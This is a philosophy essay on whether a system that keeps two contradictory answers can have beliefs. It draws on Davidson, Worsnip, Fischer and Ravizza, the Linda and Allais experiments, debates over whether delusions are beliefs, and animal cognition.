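Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, defends the taking condition by arguing that people are responsible for how they reason. He imagines a creature whose wiring takes it straight from the axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's Last Theorem. The creature never approves the step, so nobody could praise or blame it for its reasoning, just as nobody is to blame for seeing two equal lines as unequal in an optical illusion. This may be a good reason to say that the creature hasn't inferred the theorem, but it isn't a reason to deny that the creature believes it.

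Inferring against one's own judgement is also odd. McHugh and Way imagine someone who concludes from her horoscope that she will pass a test, while judging that horoscopes are no evidence about tests. Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, describes such a state of mind as either impossible or seriously irrational. The difference matters for the unmoved system. If knowingly keeping two clashing beliefs is only irrational, the system can have both, but if it is impossible, the system lacks at least one of them. McHugh and Way don't decide the matter for inference, but they suggest, citing Davidson, that if blatantly contradictory beliefs are impossible, it must be because there is a limit to how irrational anyone can be.

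### Breaking one's own rules

Davidson asked how irrationality is possible at all. Socrates thought that nobody could act against their better judgement. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*, he says that nobody who believes a better course is open to him will continue on his present one. Davidson disagreed and, according to *On Two Solutions to Akrasia*, held that a person acts against her better judgement if she acts intentionally, believes she could do something else, and judges that the other thing would be better, all things considered.

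On Davidson's early explanation, a weak-willed person resembles Lewis Carroll's Tortoise, who accepts an argument's premises but doesn't draw its conclusion. Suppose Ana judges that, given everything she knows, it would be better to stay at home and work than to go to a party. To act on this judgement, she has to conclude that staying at home is better, without the qualification "given everything she knows". According to *Davidson on Actions* (Li 2014), Davidson's weak-willed agent doesn't take this step and instead reaches an unconditional judgement from a competing consideration. Ana thinks that the party would be fun, concludes that going is better, and goes. She can be irrational without believing a contradiction, because her first judgement is about what her evidence favours and her second is about what is better.

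In *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (2004, first published in 1982), Davidson calls irrationality "a failure within the house of reason". A stone is not irrational, because it has no reasons. Davidson's example is a man who trips over a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge so that it won't hurt anyone. On the way home he realises that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off his tram, goes back, and puts the branch where he found it. Suppose he did this even though he had judged that, all things considered, the journey wasn't worth the trouble. The danger from the branch gave him a reason to go back, but he had no reason to ignore his own principle that he should do what he judges best. His wish to move the branch caused him to ignore the principle, but it was not a reason against the principle.

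In such a case one mental state causes another without being a reason for it. Davidson noticed that this happens all the time between two people. If I grow a flower to lure you into my garden, my wish causes you to come in, but your reason for coming is to see the flower. He suggested that an irrational mind is divided in a similar way, into parts that are each fairly coherent. *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* discusses John Heil's objection that irrationality can occur without any division. Heil's example is Wayne, who insults a student against his better judgement. Perhaps Wayne's urge to be rude was stronger than the value he put on being rude. The article defends Davidson, but Heil's simpler account seems to fit the unmoved system better, since that system considers both of its answers together and admits that they clash.

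In "Incoherence and Irrationality" (1985), Davidson argued that the standards an irrational person breaks must be her own, or we would only be complaining that she differs from us. A case from Safaei (2024), in *Rationality and Responding to Normative Reasons*, illustrates the point. Bernard has asked for a gin and tonic, and the glass in front of him contains petrol that looks and smells like one. If he concludes that he ought to drink it and then leaves it alone for no reason, he does what the facts favour but is still irrational by his own standards.

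Davidson thought Bernard could not escape the charge by saying that he never accepted the rule about doing what he thinks he ought to do. In Davidson's view, every creature with thoughts has the basic standards of consistency and good reasoning, because nothing could count as thinking unless those standards applied to it. He admitted that this sounds authoritarian.

Davidson didn't specify how far someone can depart from these standards before they stop being hers. The answer depends on what makes a standard hers, which might be that she mostly follows it or that she endorses it. Davidson's argument supports only the first, because an interpreter identifies a lapse by the coherence of the thoughts around it. An unmoved system whose other answers are coherent therefore breaks a standard of its own when it contradicts itself about the drawer. If no clash ever led it to change anything and its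 answers were muddled throughout, it would have the standard only as the Tortoise has C, as a sentence it agrees with. Davidson would then say that it has no beliefs and so can't be irrational.

Dividing the mind into parts can't raise this limit very far. Each part needs enough beliefs to make sense of what the system does under that part's influence. If each clashing belief had a part to itself, it would be separated from the other beliefs that make it a belief about a key or a drawer.

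### When the clash is in full view

Worsnip locates the limit in individual beliefs. On his full definition, a set of attitudes is incoherent if and only if anyone who has the whole set is disposed to give up at least one of them under full transparency, and this disposition is part of what makes at least some of them the attitudes they are. Transparency is full when the person knows and consciously believes that she has all the attitudes, and no self-deception or division of the mind hides this from her.

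Worsnip wants to separate incoherence from other faults. Someone who believes the Moon landings were faked can be fully aware of her belief and feel no pressure to drop it. But if she calmly said "I believe the key is in the drawer, I believe the drawer is empty, and I know they can't both be true", we would wonder whether she meant it.

The unmoved system appears to have those three beliefs:

1. The key is in the drawer.
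2. The drawer is empty.
3. These can't both be true.

The system may not meet the condition of full transparency. It admits that it *said* both things, but it might regard one as a mere output rather than a belief. Or it may be disposed to revise while something masks the disposition, in which case Worsnip can allow that it has all three beliefs and is incoherent.

But suppose that transparency is full and the system has no disposition, not even a masked one. If Worsnip is right that the set is incoherent, the system doesn't have all three beliefs, though his definition doesn't determine which one is missing. If the system goes to the drawer whenever it needs the key, it probably lacks the belief that the drawer is empty. It may instead lack the third belief, in which case it didn't believe what it admitted and was a blind system all along.

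Recognition counts against the unmoved system here, as it did when the interpreter had to explain that system's admission. The blind system doesn't have the third belief, and the first two alone aren't strictly a claim and its denial, so Worsnip's definition gives no reason to deny that it holds both.

A critic may insist that the unmoved system has all three beliefs and no disposition to revise them, and that Worsnip has ruled it out by definition. But the definition applies to *anyone* who has the set, so a single exception would mean that the set isn't incoherent in Worsnip's sense. Ana could then hold the same three beliefs without being incoherent, which nobody wants to say. So a critic who accepts the exception has to reject or change the definition. A modest change would follow Lewis's treatment of the faulty calculator and require the disposition only in normal members of a kind.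 This would allow an isolated unmoved system to have the three beliefs, but not a whole kind of such systems.

### Seeing a reason and reacting to it

Philosophers of moral responsibility have a more developed vocabulary for people who see what they should do and don't do it. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish *receptivity*, the capacity to recognise reasons, from *reactivity*, the capacity to turn those reasons into choices and actions. They apply both terms to the mechanism that produces an action, such as ordinary deliberation or an irresistible compulsion.

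Fischer and Ravizza think moral responsibility requires much more receptivity to reasons (recognising them) than reactivity (acting on them). A responsible agent must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that others can understand. It would be hard to understand someone who thought a £100 ticket too expensive but saw no objection to the same ticket at £200. Reactivity can be very weak. The same mechanism need only lead the agent to do otherwise in one possible situation where she has sufficient reason to, and for that reason. If Fischer and Ravizza required more, weak-willed people would escape blame for acts that we do blame them for. But an agent who wouldn't react to any reason is not responsible. They think one reaction is enough because reactivity is "all of a piece", so a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any.

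Alfred Mele raised an objection using the case of Fred, who is terrified of leaving his house. Fred has stayed indoors for ten years and won't even go to his daughter's wedding next door, but he would run outside if the house were on fire. He would react to that one reason for leaving, but it still seems harsh to hold him responsible for missing the wedding.

Belief may well work in a similar way. Someone can repeatedly ignore a clash between two beliefs and still have both, but the same may not be true of a system that no clash could ever move. Worsnip's definition and Cherniak's standard of minimal rationality also require some response, though they allow a great deal of failure. If an experimenter rewrites the unmoved system until it gives consistent answers, its new behaviour does not show that the old mechanism could respond to a clash.

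Other parts of the theory don't carry over:

- We ask whether someone is responsible for an action when we already assume that she has beliefs and desires. A two-year-old has beliefs about where the biscuits are, though she may be responsible for nothing. Failing Fischer and Ravizza's test is therefore no evidence that a system has no beliefs.
- People can choose to act against a decisive reason, as the smoker does, but they don't choose their beliefs in that way. If Ana sees that the evidence settles that the drawer is empty, she has more or less come to believe it. There is more room for a gap when two beliefs clash, because the clash doesn't tell her which one to drop. She could still suspend judgement on both.
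- Incentives reveal what the will can do, as the fire does with Fred. They don't work in the same way on belief. An offer of £1,000 to stop believing that the key is in the drawer gives Ana a reason to *want* to stop, but it tells her nothing about the key.
- Reactivity in belief is probably not all of a piece. A man may correct his arithmetic the moment someone points out a slip and never correct his opinion of his brother.

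The last difference makes Mele's objection more serious for belief than for action. If the unmoved system once withdrew an answer about umbrellas because it clashed with another answer, that would show that a clash can move it, but not whether it could also withdraw an answer about the drawer for that reason.

### Keeping to a norm that is not one's own

Fischer and Ravizza add that the mechanism must be the agent's own. She makes it hers by coming to see herself as a fair target for other people's praise and blame. So it should also be possible for something to do what a norm requires without holding the norm as its own.

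Safaei uses Kant's shopkeeper, the classic case, to separate acting in accordance with a reason from responding to it. The shopkeeper pays close attention to what is fair and always charges fair prices, but only because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Similarly, the retrained system has stopped contradicting itself about the drawer, but the contradiction had nothing to do with why it stopped.

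For Safaei, responding to the reason itself takes a kind of know-how, a competence in using a consideration as the reason it is. Safaei warns against asking for too much, because children respond to reasons without having the concept of a reason. Someone can also misjudge her own performance, as when she bakes the best pie in the world but believes it is one of the worst. A system could have this know-how for clashes between its answers without having any opinion about coherence. A system that accepts the norm but isn't moved by it does have an opinion about coherence, but it has not yet shown that it knows how to respond to such clashes.

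Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* applies a related contrast to language models, between responding to norms and owning one's claims. A system responds to norms if it keeps track of them, adjusts and makes repairs. It owns its claims if it treats them as commitments it has to answer for. (Leighton calls responsiveness "norm-sensitivity", but it doesn't require the system to recognise that anything is wrong.) In one of Leighton's examples, a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, then apologises and says Canberra when a user corrects it. In a new conversation, the model may say Sydney again. Leighton concludes that the model never genuinely revised anything, and that it is responsive without owning its claims.

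The example doesn't show that much. A man who can't form new memories might sincerely take back what he said about Sydney and say it again an hour later. While he remembers the conversation, he can own the mistake as fully as anyone, but he has no way to keep the correction. Leighton also argues that giving a model a record of its earlier statements would not be enough, because it would have to treat them as binding and try to reconcile them when they conflict. That is a better test of ownership than memory, but it tests responsibility for what one says. Leighton assumes from the start that language models have no beliefs, so the contrast can't be used to show that they have none.

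Fleig-Goldstein distinguishes conforming to a norm from adhering to it. A dog that has learnt not to take food from the table conforms, but may stop when the family leaves the room. Adhering to a norm means being committed to it, and he follows the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami in holding that a commitment is more than a disposition. A person committed to a norm criticises herself when she breaks it, or at least accepts criticism, and tries to do better. Being disposed to *acquire* a disposition isn't enough for commitment either. Someone who would soon become addicted to a drug if he tried it is not committed to taking it just because of that.

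On this account an agent can be committed to a norm while breaking it, so the unmoved system might be committed to coherence even though it keeps both answers. Whether it is depends on exactly what its norm is. Fleig-Goldstein compares two vegans starving on a desert island who both eat meat. One thinks she is doing wrong. The other thinks veganism has an exception for survival. If something strengthened their self-control, the first might stop eating meat, but the second would carry on, because she has not failed by her own standard.

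The unmoved system could be like either of them. It may hold that it should never keep two clashing answers, and fail to follow this norm about the drawer. Or it may hold the same norm with an exception for drawers, in which case it conforms perfectly to its own strange norm and hasn't failed by its own standard. Its admission that the answers clash doesn't show which norm it holds, since it could say the same thing in either case. Removing possible obstacles, as in the test for a masked capacity, might show this. Davidson would allow an exception for drawers only if there were few others like it, because a norm of coherence with an exception for every subject would not require anything.

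## What do irrational people show about the conditions for belief?

Davidson did not say how many times a person can break a norm before it stops being their own. Research on human reasoning shows that ordinary people often break norms of coherence, yet we still take them to have beliefs. Some don't recognise the norm they are breaking, while others accept it and break it anyway. People with delusions are a harder case, because philosophers disagree about whether delusions are beliefs.

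### Linda the bank teller

According to the conjunction rule, two things can't be more probable together than either is alone. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(B), since B is true whenever A and B both are. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people follow the rule by describing a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination as a student, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. The two that mattered were "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement".

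Most people ranked "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller", which breaks the conjunction rule. They included 89% of undergraduates with no background in statistics, 90% of graduate students who had taken at least one course, and 85% of doctoral students who had taken several advanced ones. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge probability by resemblance. They asked another 88 students how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group, and 85% put active feminists first, feminist bank tellers second and bank tellers last. This order is sensible as a ranking of resemblance but not of probability.

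Someone ranking eight statements may never compare those two, so Tversky and Kahneman made the comparison harder to avoid. They asked 142 undergraduates which of the two statements was more probable, and 85% still chose the feminist bank teller. They also gave 58 students two arguments and asked which was more convincing. One was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, while some bank tellers aren't feminists and Linda might be one of those. The other was that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. Of these students, 65% preferred the second argument, so they rejected the reason for the rule even after reading it. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did much better once the comparison was plain, and only 36% of them broke the rule.

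### Not understanding a rule and not applying it

Kahneman and Tversky distinguish two kinds of error in *On the Study of Statistical Intuitions* (1982). A person makes an *error of application* if there is evidence that she knows and accepts a rule but didn't apply it. She makes an *error of comprehension* if she doesn't recognise that the rule she broke is valid. Both errors can produce the same wrong answer, so to tell them apart an experimenter has to follow up by stating the rule, giving the argument for it, or making its relevance obvious.

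The 65% who preferred the argument from resemblance seem to have made an error of comprehension, since they were insensitive to the conjunction rule, at least in Linda's case. The doctoral students who misranked the eight statements more likely made an error of application, since people with similar training mostly got the answer right when the comparison was obvious. Their mistake is closer to Lewis's about the street and the railway than to the unmoved system's. The unmoved system doesn't fit either category well, because it recognises that the rule applies to its own two answers and still keeps both. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould was closer to the system's position when he wrote that he knew the right answer to the Linda problem but that a little figure in his head kept shouting that she couldn't be just a bank teller. But his considered answer followed the rule, and only an impression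 persisted, as two lines can still look unequal after someone has measured them and found them equal.

Critics dispute whether the participants broke the rule. "Linda is a bank teller" may seem to mean that she is a bank teller who is *not* a feminist when it appears next to a statement about a feminist bank teller, and it is no mistake to think that less probable. Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, presents a reply based on a version in which each participant saw only one of the two statements. The 86 people in that version still ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable, at 3.3 on average against 4.4 for the bank teller. This shows that the contrast between the statements can't be the whole explanation. But nobody judged both statements, so the result doesn't show that any one person had clashing opinions.

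Others suspect that participants take "probable" to mean something like "plausible". The fallacy becomes much rarer when researchers ask how many people out of 100 fit each description, as Tversky and Kahneman found with other material. The new wording may remove an ambiguity or make it easier to see that one group contains the other. In *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2009) repeated the Linda experiment with small cash rewards for a correct answer. They found significantly fewer errors, and fewer still when participants could consult one another. Many of the original errors were therefore probably misreadings of the question or mistakes in applying the rules of probability.

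Even the participants who did not understand the rule had beliefs about Linda. We explain their ranking by saying that they believed she had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination, and thought this made her sound like a feminist. Their misunderstanding was limited, so an interpreter could still draw on their many other coherent beliefs.

### Reading the case for a rule

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky went further in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), by letting people change their answers after reading an argument. The axiom, which the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle, is a norm for how preferences fit together, so it is related to the norms of coherence for beliefs. The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that lead many people to break the axiom. Suppose Ana will draw one of 100 numbered tickets. She chooses between A and B, and then,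 in a separate draw, between C and D.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| B | nothing | £5m | £1m |
| C | £1m | £1m | nothing |
| D | nothing | £5m | nothing |

Many people choose A, which makes them rich for certain, and then D, which offers a much bigger prize than C at nearly the same odds. This combination violates the sure-thing principle. Tickets 12–100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they shouldn't affect either choice. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C, and B is identical to D. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D. If *u* is the value Ana puts on a prize, expected utility theory requires 0.11*u*(£1m) to be greater than 0.10*u*(£5m) + 0.01*u*(nothing) for her to prefer A to B, and smaller for her to prefer D to C.

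Savage himself broke the principle when Allais put such a problem to him in Paris in 1952. After thinking it over, he decided that his first choice had been a mistake and changed it. Slovic and Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. Their 29 participants made hypothetical choices, read an argument against the choices they had made, and chose again. Breaking the principle was still the most common pattern.

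Economists at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the experiment with 147 people and real money. At first, 60 participants broke the principle. After reading the argument for it, 32 of them changed their choices to comply and 28 did not. The other 87 read Allais's defence of breaking the principle, and 33 of them then broke it. The total number of people breaking it rose only from 60 to 61.

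The 28 who didn't change may not be like the unmoved system. Some may have rejected the norm, agreeing with Allais that it is reasonable to break the principle. Others may not have followed the argument. To find people who accept a norm and still don't act on it, an experimenter has to ask them about the norm first. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck did this in an experiment published in 2022. They asked participants which rules they wanted their choices to obey, and 83% selected the sure-thing principle. Of these, 75% then broke it. When Nielsen and Rehbeck showed the rule-breakers this conflict, 34% changed their choices, 16% dropped the rule, and about half did neither.

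Of the people in the experiments, these are the most like the unmoved system. They endorsed a rule, had the chance to see that their choices broke it, and kept both the rule and the choices. Perhaps the stakes were too low for them to bother. But we can't explain their choices without saying what they believed about the prizes and the odds, so someone can see a breach, leave it alone and still have beliefs. The experiment doesn't show whether this would be true of someone who left *every* breach alone.

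### Are delusions beliefs?

A person with Capgras delusion thinks that an impostor has replaced someone close to her. Bergamaschi Ganapini, in *A Minimalist Threshold for Epistemically Irrational Beliefs*, describes a woman who insisted that an impostor had replaced her son. When someone pointed out how alike the two men looked, she said that the impostor had different-coloured eyes and was less brawny, and that her real son would not kiss her.

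Lisa Bortolotti argues in *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2010) that delusions are typically beliefs. Her opponents deny this because delusions clash with what else the person thinks, resist evidence, and often fail to guide action. Bortolotti answers that ordinary beliefs have the same faults:

- *Coherence.* One patient said that her husband had died and that his body had been cremated four years before, and also that he was a patient on her ward. But people without any disorder have inconsistent opinions too.
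- *Evidence.* The woman with the impostor son explained away everything that counted against her. A racist can do much the same with evidence about the people he despises.
- *Action.* Many people with Capgras delusion never search for the missing relative. But plenty of people fail to act on their sincere convictions, and some people with delusions do act on theirs.

Bortolotti concludes that good beliefs meet these standards, but that a state can be a belief without meeting them. In a passage that Bergamaschi Ganapini quotes, she counts guiding action "among the desiderata for rational beliefs", not among the necessary conditions for ascribing a belief.

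Her comparison shows that a belief can have any one of these faults, but not that a state could have all three in full and still be a belief. Bergamaschi Ganapini asks what would then distinguish a belief from an imagining, which can also ignore the evidence, clash with other attitudes and have no effect outside a game. Sincerely claiming to believe something isn't enough, because people can be wrong about what they believe. A man may sincerely say that his husband is faithful, yet feel sad and ask more questions than usual each time the husband calls to say he is working late. The woman with the impostor son does not have all three faults in full, however, because her delusion produces further thoughts that fit it and she defends it when challenged.

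### Beliefs that a person could revise

Grace Helton, in *The Revisability View of Belief*, counts a state as a belief only if the believer's psychology allows her to revise it rationally in response to any sufficiently strong evidence against it that is available to her. To test this, we hold the workings of the believer's mind fixed and ask whether there is any possible situation in which the evidence would change her view, even if that takes years. The change must also be in the right direction and happen in the right way. Suppose a newspaper reports the capture of an alien, and the shock makes a reader fall off his chair and hit his head. If the blow destroys his belief that there are no aliens, he has not revised it rationally.

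Helton's argument has two main premises:

1. If a person has strong evidence against one of her beliefs, she is under some rational obligation to revise it.
2. She can only be under that obligation if she is able to revise it.

It follows that if someone is unable to revise a state, that state isn't a belief. The second premise, that people can revise the beliefs they ought to revise, may look false. Sharon Ryan describes a woman who trusts a friend so completely that she can't choose to stop believing in the friend's innocence, even after the police prove that the friend robbed her. Surely she ought to stop. Helton agrees, but she doesn't require that people can revise their beliefs at will. The woman might change her mind if her affection for the friend cooled. If nothing could change her mind, Helton thinks it is no longer clear that she ought to change it.

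Imagine a woman who learns that the farmers' market is on Fridays and then suffers a small brain lesion, whose only effect is that she can't change this view. The market moves to Sundays. She sees the flyers, her friends tell her, and she even comes across the market on a Sunday, but she still turns up with her bags every Friday. Helton accepts the surprising consequence that this woman doesn't believe the market is on Fridays, even though she says it is, acts on it and reasons from it. Helton argues that each of these three signs can occur without belief. For example, a child pretending to be an elephant acts on the pretence, and a geometry student reasons from a supposition she wants to refute. This argument has the same gap as Bortolotti's, in reverse. Perhaps none of the signs is enough alone, but the woman shows all three together.

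Michael Bishop raises a problem about how beliefs explain actions. He imagines betting on two claims he believes and on a third claim. He sees that this claim follows from the other two, but it is too complex for him to revise. His quicker sister places the same bets and could revise all three. Helton has to say that the sister believes the third claim while Bishop only accepts it, even though they bet the same way. Helton grants this, and also that beliefs guide action only because they are a kind of acceptance, not because they are beliefs. Anyone who identifies beliefs by how they make sense of choices, as Davidson and Lewis did, will see these concessions as a reason to reject her view.

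Neil Van Leeuwen agrees with much of Helton's view but objects to deriving it from an obligation. A couple's insistence that their dog ought to come when they call doesn't show that the dog can hear them. We should test its hearing before deciding whether the demand makes sense. Helton replies that her argument gives only a strong reason for her view, and that she would abandon it if psychologists found that hardly any human states were revisable.

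### Masked capacities

Flores, in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, defends a similar condition without Helton's first premise. She doesn't think every believer is obliged to revise, because animals have beliefs and we don't hold them to that obligation. She argues from the purpose of the concept of belief. People need to know which of one another's attitudes they can hope to change by offering evidence, rather than by bullying or distraction, and calling an attitude a belief tells them that it is one of those. Flores concludes that believers must have the *capacity* to update the attitude rationally when they get evidence that bears on it.

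According to Flores, factors such as distraction, social pressure, the wish to keep a belief, and difficulty suppressing automatic thoughts can mask this capacity. Helton adds strong emotion. A mask leaves the capacity in place, so a condition that stops a person from revising a belief by removing the capacity is not a mask.

Lacking the capacity to respond to evidence is different from having it and failing to use it. Caterpillars find food by climbing trees towards the light. If someone puts a lamp at the foot of the tree, they climb down and starve, because a fixed mechanism turns them towards whichever side is brighter. Flores thinks that bees, however, can update their mental maps when another bee's dance tells them where pollen is. If so, we should expect new information about where food is to change where bees search, but not which way caterpillars climb.

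| | Masked capacity | No capacity |
|---|---|---|
| The interference goes and the evidence stays the same | The attitude changes | The attitude stays as it was |
| Evidence varies in strength, without interference | Strong evidence changes the attitude more than weak evidence | Strength makes no difference |
| Something does change the attitude | One piece of evidence may be enough | It takes repeated exposure, injury or some other non-rational cause |

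An experiment that Helton describes comes close to the first of these tests. Researchers asked people for their views on neuro-enhancement, the use of medicines to improve healthy people's abilities, and let them choose one of eight short arguments to read. People tended to pick an argument they already agreed with, and their views hardly changed. People whom the researchers encouraged to read an opposing argument moderated their views. This suggests that the first group's views had looked fixed because people avoided evidence that could have affected them.

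Flores offers two reasons to think that people with delusions have a masked capacity too. The first is that they work hard to avoid evidence against the delusion, which would be odd if the evidence could have no effect. This is suggestive, but people also avoid things that are merely unpleasant. Bergamaschi Ganapini quotes a writer who had been convinced that she was dead and avoided signs that she was alive because they "pointed to my insanity". She may have feared what the evidence implied about her, whether or not it could have changed her mind.

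Flores's second reason is stronger. In cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment in which patients examine their thoughts and the evidence for them, many patients respond to the evidence and give up their delusions. Flores also cites findings that patients who get better at overriding cognitive biases in general find it easier to abandon their delusions, as we would expect if the biases were masking a capacity to respond to evidence. Still, the therapy doesn't work for everyone, and a patient might improve because repeated sessions have made the thought less frightening. To rule that out, a therapist would have to show that the change depended on what the evidence was. That would show that the patient had the capacity, but the question would remain open for patients the therapy didn't help.

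### Can masking explain away every failure?

If a patient recovers, a defender of the capacity view can say that her capacity was masked, and if she never recovers, that it is still masked. Nothing could then count against the claim that her delusion is a belief. Bergamaschi Ganapini makes the related complaint that we can't decide what counts as a mask for belief until we know which states are beliefs.

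The view can avoid this if researchers identify the masks independently. They might suspect that fear is preventing a patient from revising, check whether it has the same effect on her uncontroversial beliefs, and predict that she will revise once it subsides. If she still doesn't revise then, the prediction has failed. On Flores's test, a single failure to update in suitable conditions, with no mask at work, is enough to show that an attitude is not a belief. In practice, researchers can't be sure they have removed every mask, so any conclusion that the capacity is absent is provisional. The same is true of claims about most abilities, and doctors can still conclude that a patient has lost her hearing.

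Bergamaschi Ganapini also argues that some masks damage the capacity itself. Her example is Bob, who is so depressed that he can't respond to the evidence that people love him. He sees things clearly again when the depression lifts, but until then he seems to believe that nobody loves him and to lack the capacity to revise that belief. His depression changes how he thinks, unlike the packing around a glass, which leaves the glass as fragile as it was.

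Helton could answer that Bob still has an ordinary human mind, and that recovery is one of the situations in which he would revise his belief. But the woman with the lesion would also revise her view about the market if surgeons could repair the lesion, so Helton would need to explain why the woman counts as unable to revise it. Helton asks what the woman could do while the lesion remains, but would have to ask what Bob could do without his depression. Perhaps a depressed person can still reason about his own case a little, with help, in a way that the woman can't. If so, Bob's capacity is weak rather than absent. If depression left him with no such ability, the capacity view would imply that he had temporarily stopped believing that nobody loved him, which is hard to accept.

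A further objection is that the capacity view can't distinguish belief from make-believe. A child pretends that a banana is a telephone and stops when the game ends. Bergamaschi Ganapini suggests that the child could have revised her imagining in the light of the evidence all along, just as she could a belief. Flores has a good reply. The child could see throughout the game that it was a banana, and she believed that it was. She stopped pretending because she had finished playing, not because the evidence had changed. Similarly, someone who imagines a tropical holiday while marking essays has excellent evidence that she is at home. She believes that she is at home and carries on imagining the holiday.

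### A different kind of attitude

Van Leeuwen thinks that some states that resist evidence are a different kind of attitude from ordinary belief, rather than beliefs whose responsiveness to evidence is masked. He separates *factual beliefs*, which respond to evidence and guide action whenever they are relevant, from *religious credences*, which express an allegiance or an outlook on life and guide action mainly in certain settings. (“Credence” here does not mean a probability.) His example is set in September 1977, a month after Elvis Presley's death. Sam hasn't seen the news and plans to look up Elvis's concert dates. Terry has seen the news but rejects it, and has set up a shrine. Both say that Elvis is alive. A newspaper would change Sam's mind at once, but more evidence might only make Terry more devoted.

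A defender of masking could say that Terry's devotion is the mask. Van Leeuwen's account instead predicts that Terry's attitude will be weak where accuracy matters and devotion doesn't. If Terry would never risk money on a ticket to an Elvis concert, that would fit a religious credence better than a masked factual belief. If she bought a ticket and was astonished when the concert didn't happen, it would be hard to deny that she believed Elvis was alive.

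Levy, in *Belief and the failure to act or infer*, argues that we can explain most such cases without a second kind of attitude. People often take their views from sources they trust. Someone who trusts those sources more than he trusts you may be right to keep his view when you argue against it, and though he looks unresponsive, he may be responding to evidence about whom to trust. Levy's example is the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another with no prize behind it, and the contestant may switch. Switching doubles the chance of winning, from 1/3 to 2/3. When the columnist Marilyn vos Savant explained this, more than 10,000 people, some with doctorates in mathematics, wrote in to deride her. They had all the evidence they needed but would have done better to defer.

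Levy also thinks people fail to act on some beliefs because they grasp too little of what follows from them, as with many people's beliefs about evolution. And some people don't believe what they say. When researchers showed Americans photographs of the crowds at the first Trump and Obama inaugurations, a substantial minority of Trump's voters said his picture had more people. Levy finds it very implausible that they believed this, and thinks they were showing their support. In another survey, respondents who endorsed an invented plot involving an army of giant raccoons also endorsed far more well-known conspiracy theories than other respondents did.

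These explanations suit politics and religion better than delusion. The woman who says her son is an impostor isn't deferring to anyone, since the people around her disagree. Nor does she seem to be joking or taking sides. We therefore need another way to decide whether her conviction is a belief, and Flores and Bergamaschi Ganapini use different tests. Flores asks whether the woman could revise it in better conditions. Bergamaschi Ganapini asks how she reacts when someone points out the conflict, and counts the story about the different-coloured eyes as a sign of belief, because the woman is trying to make her attitudes fit together.

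The two tests often give the same result, but they can give different results for the unmoved system. Suppose that the clash between its answers troubles it and it keeps inventing explanations, but no evidence could lead it to give up the claim that the key is in the drawer. That claim may be one of its beliefs by Bergamaschi Ganapini's test, but it can't be by Flores's. Or suppose that the clash doesn't trouble it, but it would drop the claim as soon as it looked in the drawer and saw no key. Then it passes Flores's test but fails Bergamaschi Ganapini's. Flores's condition is about evidence, so it belongs with norms of correspondence. A system can meet it and still never change an answer merely because that answer conflicts with another.

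## Must a believer understand that it could be wrong?

Flores thinks that bees can update their mental maps, and she counts animals as believers. Davidson denied that any creature without language could believe anything. He thought that a believer must understand that it might be mistaken about the world, and that only language users understand this. If he was right, some grasp of a norm of correspondence between belief and world is a constitutive condition on belief. Animals are a good test of this, because they often change their behaviour when the evidence changes but can't state any norm.

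### The missing coin

Davidson gave the argument briefly at the end of "Thought and Talk" (1975) and at more length in "Rational Animals" (1982). The later paper begins with an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm, in which a dog chases a cat that swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog misses the swerve and barks up a nearby oak. Malcolm thought it obvious that the dog believes the cat is in the oak. Davidson replied that nobody can have a belief about a tree without many other beliefs, for instance that trees grow and need water, and that nothing the dog does shows it has these. That makes it hard to say exactly what the dog believes, but it doesn't show that the dog believes nothing.

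Davidson's main argument is about surprise. Suppose Ana believes that there is a coin in her pocket, empties the pocket, finds no coin and is surprised. According to Davidson, her surprise requires more than losing that belief. She must be aware of a contrast between what she believed before and what she believes now, so she comes to believe that her earlier belief was false. This is a belief about a belief, which she couldn't have without the concept of belief. Being startled is different from being surprised, and a loud bang might startle her without any of this.

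He gave some steps of the argument much more support than others.

| Step | Davidson's support for it |
|---|---|
| A creature with one belief must have many | An argument: a belief is about a tree or a coin only because of the beliefs around it |
| A creature with beliefs must have the concept of belief | The argument from surprise, which assumes that every believer can be surprised |
| A creature with the concept of belief must grasp the contrast between true and false | An appeal to the concept itself, since a belief is a state that can be true or false |
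| Communicating in language is enough for grasping the contrast | An argument: two speakers can disagree only if each takes the other to be talking about the same world |
| Nothing except language would be enough | An analogy |

Davidson admitted that he didn't know how to prove the last step. He offered an analogy with someone bolted to the ground, who can see an object's direction but needs a second viewpoint to work out its distance. Similarly, he suggested, a creature gets the idea of a world independent of its own view only by comparing its reactions with another speaker's. Such comparison may be one way to get the idea, but the analogy doesn't rule out others.

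The step about surprise is also weaker than it looks. In 1928 the psychologist Otto Tinklepaugh let a monkey watch him put a piece of banana under a cup, then secretly replaced it with lettuce. The monkey picked up the cup, left the lettuce, searched around and under the cup, and sometimes shrieked at the people present. Monkeys that had seen lettuce go under the cup ate it. So the monkey wasn't merely startled, but was reacting to a mismatch between what it expected and what it found. To react this way, it had to represent the banana and see the lettuce, but it isn't clear that it also had to think about its own earlier state. Much the same might be true of Ana, whose first thought is probably about the coin.

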